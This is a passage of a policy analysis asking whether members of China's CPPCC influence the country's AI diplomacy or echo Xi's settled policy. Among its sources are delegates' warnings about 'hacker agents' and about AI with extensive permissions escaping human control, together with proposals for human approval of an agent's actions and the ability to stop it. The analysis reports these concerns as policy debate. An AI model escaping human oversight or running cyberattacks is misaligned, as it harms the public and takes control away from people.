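Zhang Yunquan was more worried about China falling behind. At the same Two Sessions he called for "sovereign-level" foundation models, which a country builds with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Yu quotes his warning that China might otherwise "face the risk of being sanctioned and suppressed". Zhang complained that some Chinese companies were relying on foreign open models and duplicating one another's work, which spread scarce computing power too thin. He wanted the state to coordinate resources as it had for nuclear weapons and the country's first satellite.

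Zhang's concern complicates Wang's argument, because a country that builds its public services on Chinese open models today is in roughly the position that Zhang wanted China to escape in 2024. It can keep the weights it has downloaded, but it may depend on a foreign company for the next version, and possibly on foreign chips to run it.

By September 2026, Zhang himself was speaking about sharing. People's Daily had invited five CPPCC members to a printed dialogue on AI and asked how the technology could reach more regions and groups. Zhang answered that AI embodies the common wisdom of humanity, so it should not be reserved for a few countries or create "new historical injustice". He listed what China would do:

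- offer developing countries the 5,000 AI training places that Xi had already pledged;
- build AI application centres with six groupings, among them the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and BRICS;
- bring "Mazu", an AI weather-warning system, into use in 30 countries.

Zhang presented every item on the list as something China was going to do. He did not ask for more places, different partners or a change of policy.

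He was answering a different question, so he had not necessarily changed his mind. A person can want China both to control its own models and to train engineers from Ghana. The two aims conflict only when resources are short, for example if the same advanced chips could go to either a laboratory in Beijing or a shared computing centre in Addis Ababa. Zhang did not discuss that choice in the dialogue, nor did Wang in his interview.

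Other members in the dialogue also called for self-reliance. Xu Xiaolan, a vice-chair of the China Zhigong Party, one of the small non-Communist parties, wanted China to control the core technologies for humanoid robots, including chips. Xu Lijin, who chairs a robotics company, made a similar case for robot operating systems and high-powered chips. Cheng Kai, who heads the China Disabled Persons' Federation, got the same question as Zhang about spreading AI's benefits and answered with ideas for disabled people in China, such as subsidies for smart aids.

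### Mostly about China

The domestic emphasis of that dialogue is typical. In her 2024 survey, Yu discussed the ideas of nine CPPCC and NPC delegates, who wanted more AI in factories, more Chinese chips, better training data, more talent and stronger security. None of the suggestions she described concerned international rules on AI or help for developing countries. The closest came from Lei Jun, founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, who suggested that universities work more closely with leading research institutions as part of a plan to train Chinese talent.

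CPPCC members often mentioned foreign countries in 2024, but mainly as competitors or sources of risk. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, spoke of competition with the United States in general models and in specialized applications. Cao Peng of the online retailer JD.com wanted domestic replacements for imported chips because of American restrictions. Zhang Qin, a manager at CCTV, feared that models trained on Western data would erase Chinese cultural knowledge.

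Two years later, the balance had not obviously changed. AI Safety in China highlighted several delegates' warnings about cybersecurity in 2026. Zhou Hongyi warned of "hacker agents", AI systems that carry out attacks. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with superhuman abilities and extensive permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Both men proposed using AI in cyber defence as the remedy, although these dangers could cross borders and governments might reasonably discuss them with one another.

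Zhou's fuller plan was just as domestic. According to China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026), he wanted public platforms to help small companies build AI agents cheaply, and government support for companies like his own that have both security and AI expertise. In the September dialogue, he added that the makers of agents should limit what data and tools an agent can reach, require human approval for important actions, and make sure that people can stop it. Zhou offered these ideas as a way to manage AI in China, though they could easily go into an international standard.

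Yu's survey focused on national strategy and AI Safety in China's on safety, and neither is a count of proposals. One of the few actual counts is provincial. Lü (2026), in *山东省政协以协商之智点燃AI发展新动能*, reports that the Shandong CPPCC had filed 59 proposals on AI since its latest annual session, 47 from members and 12 from groups. They covered subjects such as building up the industry and finding uses for AI. However, a provincial body has little reason to take up diplomacy, so Shandong is a weak guide to the National Committee's proposals.

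The National Committee's own events follow the same pattern. Xinhua's *CPPCC members discuss AI application* (2024) covers an April 2024 seminar on using AI in modern industries. A year later, a CPPCC team visited DeepSeek and other technology companies in Hangzhou to study how AI could serve China's strategic priorities (CPPCC, *Zhu Yongxin leads Zhejiang survey on AI development*, 2025). A CPPCC lecture in June 2026 was on the "intelligent economy" (CPPCC, 2026).

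Later that month, members of the Standing Committee gave 14 speeches on development. Liu Jiaqiang spoke about AI governance on behalf of the Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang, another of the small parties. He wanted companies, government and others to govern AI together so that the industry could grow in an orderly way. Cheng Hong spoke for the China Democratic League about the Belt and Road Initiative. In Xinhua's short summaries, neither speech connected AI with international affairs.

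One practical reason for this pattern is that a Chinese ministry can subsidize computing for small companies if a member persuades it to, but it cannot change UN rules without other governments. A proposal about UN rules is therefore much less likely to produce a result that the member can point to. Many of the members who speak on AI also run companies or laboratories in China, and they talk about the problems they know. Even Wang Jian discussed AI's effect on Chinese jobs and growth in a China Daily interview (2026), two days after the paper published his remarks on contributing to the world.

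### Looking for a filed proposal

The closest thing to a proposal on international AI policy came from Li Jinghong, a professor at Tsinghua University. He planned to propose an AI Promotion Law at the March 2025 session, according to Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025). The law would cover applications, inclusive services, innovation, talent, employment and international cooperation. The problems he wanted it to solve were domestic ones, such as poor public understanding of AI, slow coordination of rules, a shortage of good data and disputes over copyright. The newspaper did not report what the cooperation provisions would require, and its story appeared before the session opened, so it does not show whether he submitted the proposal.

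A search of public sources found no proposal that a National Committee member or a small party had filed on AI at the UN, WAICO, training for the Global South, international AI standards, or safety talks with other governments. Such proposals may still exist, because the search did not cover the CPPCC's newspaper or its spokesperson's press conferences, and the CPPCC publishes only some of the proposals it files.

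## Do members shape China's AI diplomacy or repeat it?

CPPCC members could have influenced China's AI diplomacy without filing a proposal on it, since officials may also encounter their ideas in newspapers and at meetings. To show that a particular member did, an outsider would need evidence that the member raised an idea before the government adopted it and that a specific detail of the idea later appeared in the policy. The outsider would also need a ministry's reply or similar record linking the two. Shared wording is evidence only that a member and a minister agree, and the member may have taken it from the minister's speech.

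Some CPPCC proposals shape policy. *Expertise and Responsiveness in People's Political Consultative Conferences* (Wiebrecht 2024) describes a 2017 proposal by Chen Xuejun, a member of Guangzhou's city-level conference, to include disabled people in family-based pension services. The city's civil affairs bureau drafted a plan to do this and negotiated it with the finance bureau and the disabled persons' federation. The district governments then approved it.

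A favourable reply does not by itself show that a member influenced policy. In 2025 Yang Ying, a member of the conference in Shanghai's Pudong district, suggested bringing international economic organizations there. The official reply, the Pudong New Area Commerce Commission's *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第030号提案的答复* (2025), is labelled "resolved or adopted". But it describes a programme that the district had started four years earlier, in 2021, and Pudong already had 46 such organizations.

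### Who came first?

The known dates suggest that CPPCC members did not influence the creation of WAICO. Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025. Wang Jian and Miao Wei published their views on AI in March 2026, and the CPPCC held its meeting on July 31, 2026, 15 days after 29 countries signed the founding agreement.

An earlier call from a member for an international AI body could change this result if it was specific enough. China had supported discussing such a body within the UN framework since October 2023, so a member who later suggested one in general terms would have been following policy. But a member who asked in March 2024 for a separate treaty organization with headquarters in Shanghai would have a serious claim to have influenced WAICO. A short search found no such call. The Shanghai Information Office's story on the city's members in March 2025, four months before Li's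 speech, describes an AI proposal about regulation, not an international body. This is only slight evidence that no member made such a call, since the story covers only a few members' ideas.

Xinhua's *China-proposed global AI cooperation organization expected to narrow global tech gap* (2025) presents WAICO as building on Xi's 2023 initiative. Chinese state media routinely credit Xi with major policies, so the article might have read the same even if a CPPCC member had thought of the organization first.

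The government also uses the Two Sessions to announce its own position. On March 7, 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters there that AI needed equal emphasis on development and security, and that "brakes should be checked before setting off", according to the Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024). He also promoted Xi's initiative. Wang set out this official line three days before Zhu Songchun spoke at the same event of AI that would benefit all of humanity.

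The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the NPC approved at its March 2026 session, contains even less that members could claim credit for. The newsletter AI Safety in China examined all 30 of the plan's mentions of AI and found "no significant shift" on international governance. The plan reaffirms China's preference for broad multilateral frameworks and its support for capacity building in the Global South. Both were established policy by 2024, so the plan appears to contain no new international idea that a member could have contributed.

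### Whose words?

The CPPCC National Committee's summary of the July 2026 meeting closely follows what Xi had already said, and the resemblance goes well beyond diplomacy.

| Subject | Xi's earlier wording | CPPCC summary, July 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's progress in AI | "comprehensive and systematic leap" (April 2025) | "overall and systematic improvement" |
| Industry | Upgrade traditional industries, grow emerging ones, plan ahead for future ones (July 17, 2026) | The same three tasks in the same order |
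| Risk | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response and a security "bottom line" (July 17, 2026) | Monitoring, early warning and a security "bottom line" |
| Global governance | A "just and equitable" system (July 17, 2026) | A "fair and equitable" system |

The April 2025 wording comes from a translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), an official summary of a meeting where the Party's leaders studied AI. Wang Huning echoed this wording in his opening remarks to the CPPCC members. The other three rows draw on Xi's speech to the World AI Conference, which People's Daily printed in full in Chinese the next day.

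Xi's term for the governance system was *gongzheng heli*, literally "just and reasonable". Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) translates it as "just and equitable", and the CPPCC's "fair and equitable" is probably another translation of the same words. The Chinese summary of the CPPCC meeting, which a search did not find, would settle this. In any case, the phrase was already a slogan when the members met. It was in the title of Xi's speech, and Xinhua had used that title for a series of commentaries, issuing the fourth ten days earlier.

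The CPPCC therefore publicly endorsed Xi's position, though individual speakers may have gone further. If one of them proposed a detailed plan for testing AI models under WAICO, the officials who drafted the summary could easily have reduced it to a line about multilateral platforms.

Zhang Yunquan's answer in the September newspaper dialogue is more revealing because it appeared under his own name. His list of what China would do for other countries matches one paragraph of Xi's July speech, in the same order. His remarks about humanity's common wisdom and "new historical injustice" also follow the speech. On this subject, Zhang was explaining government policy to readers.

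### Members who were early

A few members did raise subjects before similar official statements appeared. Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong warned about AI and cyberattacks in March 2026. In July, the chair of the World AI Conference issued a statement, also printed in People's Daily, describing the cybersecurity threat that frontier AI poses to finance, electricity, communications and transport. The statement also called for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and do.

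The timing means Zhou and Qi could have influenced the chair's statement, but their remedy was different. They wanted to use AI in cyber defence, whereas the chair wanted leading AI companies to put guardrails on their models. Many people outside the CPPCC were also worried about AI hacking by mid-2026, so the drafters could have got the idea elsewhere. Zhou did propose limits on agents, but in September, two months after the statement.

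Miao Wei's call for international cooperation on cybercrime, published in March 2026, asked for something that China had already supported for more than two years. His call came before the July statement, which urged countries to work together against transnational criminal groups that misuse AI. But the Chinese text of the 2023 initiative already had almost the same clause, covering terrorists, extremists and organized crime.

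Miao's domestic suggestions have more potential to shape policy. Xi had told the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, and the Five-Year Plan used very similar language. Miao went further by proposing a multi-department emergency system with regular drills. If the government later requires such drills, he will have suggested them early, but a ministry record would still be needed to connect the rule to his article. For now, this is the best example of a member adding detail to settled policy, and it concerns how China manages AI at home.

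### Lessons from Hainan

Research on lower-level conferences gives some reason to expect that officials use this kind of detailed advice. Wiebrecht's study covers the provincial conference in Hainan, an island in southern China, where members and groups submitted 5,446 proposals between 2005 and 2019. He took a random sample of 2,473, which contained 9,589 separate suggestions, and three coders graded the government's answer to each on a five-point scale:

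- 5: the government had acted, or explained how and when it would;
- 4: it promised support in vague terms, such as to "strengthen" or "explore" something;
- 3: it needed more research;
- 2: it agreed but lacked the money;
- 1: it rejected the suggestion on its merits.

Most answers scored 4, and far fewer scored 5. In one case that scored 5, a city had installed traffic lights at the intersection a member had named. The many vague promises are another reason to be cautious about the State Council's adoption figures, which do not separate firm commitments from general support.

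Suggestions were more likely to score a 5 if they cited existing laws or gave statistics. Displays of loyalty, such as references to Party leaders, brought no systematic advantage, which counts against the view that these conferences are only echo chambers. Technical departments, such as water affairs and finance, were generally more receptive than the police. Members of the conference's leadership also got better answers. *Taking Consultation in China Seriously*, a short article by Wiebrecht for CHOICE, includes the Standing Committee in that group. Miao Wei sits on the equivalent committee at the national level, so his ideas might be received better than an ordinary member's.

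It is hard to say how far these results apply to AI diplomacy. Hainan was the only province that released its replies, and Wiebrecht measured what officials promised, not whether they did it. More importantly, provinces do not run China's foreign policy. If central ministries respond to proposals as Hainan's officials did, members would do better to send the science ministry a costed plan for training Kenyan engineers than to call for fairer global governance.

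Wiebrecht also reports that government replies are not accessible at the national level. This may be too strong, since central departments are supposed to publish some of them, but he evidently found no set he could study in the same way. Without the replies, even a member who clearly proposed an idea first would struggle to prove that a ministry had used it.

### Advice behind closed doors

Members may also influence diplomacy in ways that leave no public trace. They submit reports on public opinion, and officials from three ministries consulted with them at the July meeting. Experts do advise the top leadership in private. At the April 2025 Politburo session, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured on AI and made policy suggestions. Xinhua reported at length what Xi said afterwards, but not what Zheng had suggested.

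This explanation is hard to test because outsiders can't distinguish private influence from no influence. The CPPCC seat may also matter less than a member's other positions. Miao used to run the industry ministry, and if he telephones a former colleague about AI standards, the colleague will probably listen because Miao held that job.

On the available evidence, CPPCC members are probably promoting settled policy in most of what they have said about AI diplomacy. Some add useful detail on domestic safety. Members may well give private advice on diplomacy, but there is no known case.

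### An expert network outside the CPPCC

Researchers have made a stronger claim of influence for the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research institutions launched in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It mainly represents China in international discussions and also advises the government. The experts around it include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

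Singer and colleagues suggest that the network "may be influencing" the thinking of China's leaders. In its launch document, the network asked for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Their main evidence is the Politburo session two months after the launch, where Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

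The order of events fits, but there is little shared detail. The Politburo summary has no thresholds and does not mention existential risk. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are also standard terms in Chinese disaster management, so Xi's staff did not need AI experts to supply them. The Carnegie paper itself notes that the Party called for a system to supervise AI safety in July 2024, seven months before the network existed. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the network largely to gain a place in global discussions, and they leave open whether the network can change domestic policy.

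These experts had been working on the subject for years, however, and some of that work is public. Fu's centre at Tsinghua University began talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in October 2019. They had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). The first official US-China talks on AI followed three months later. The scholars were therefore discussing the subject before the governments held official talks, though this does not prove that they brought the governments together.

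In 2021 a science ministry advisory committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. The same demand appeared in China's Global AI Governance Initiative two years later, and Xi repeated it in Shanghai in July 2026. No published record shows that the initiative's drafters took it from Xue's committee, and human control is a fairly obvious demand. But the committee published it first and advised a ministry, which is a closer connection to official policy than anyone has documented for a CPPCC member's ideas on AI diplomacy.
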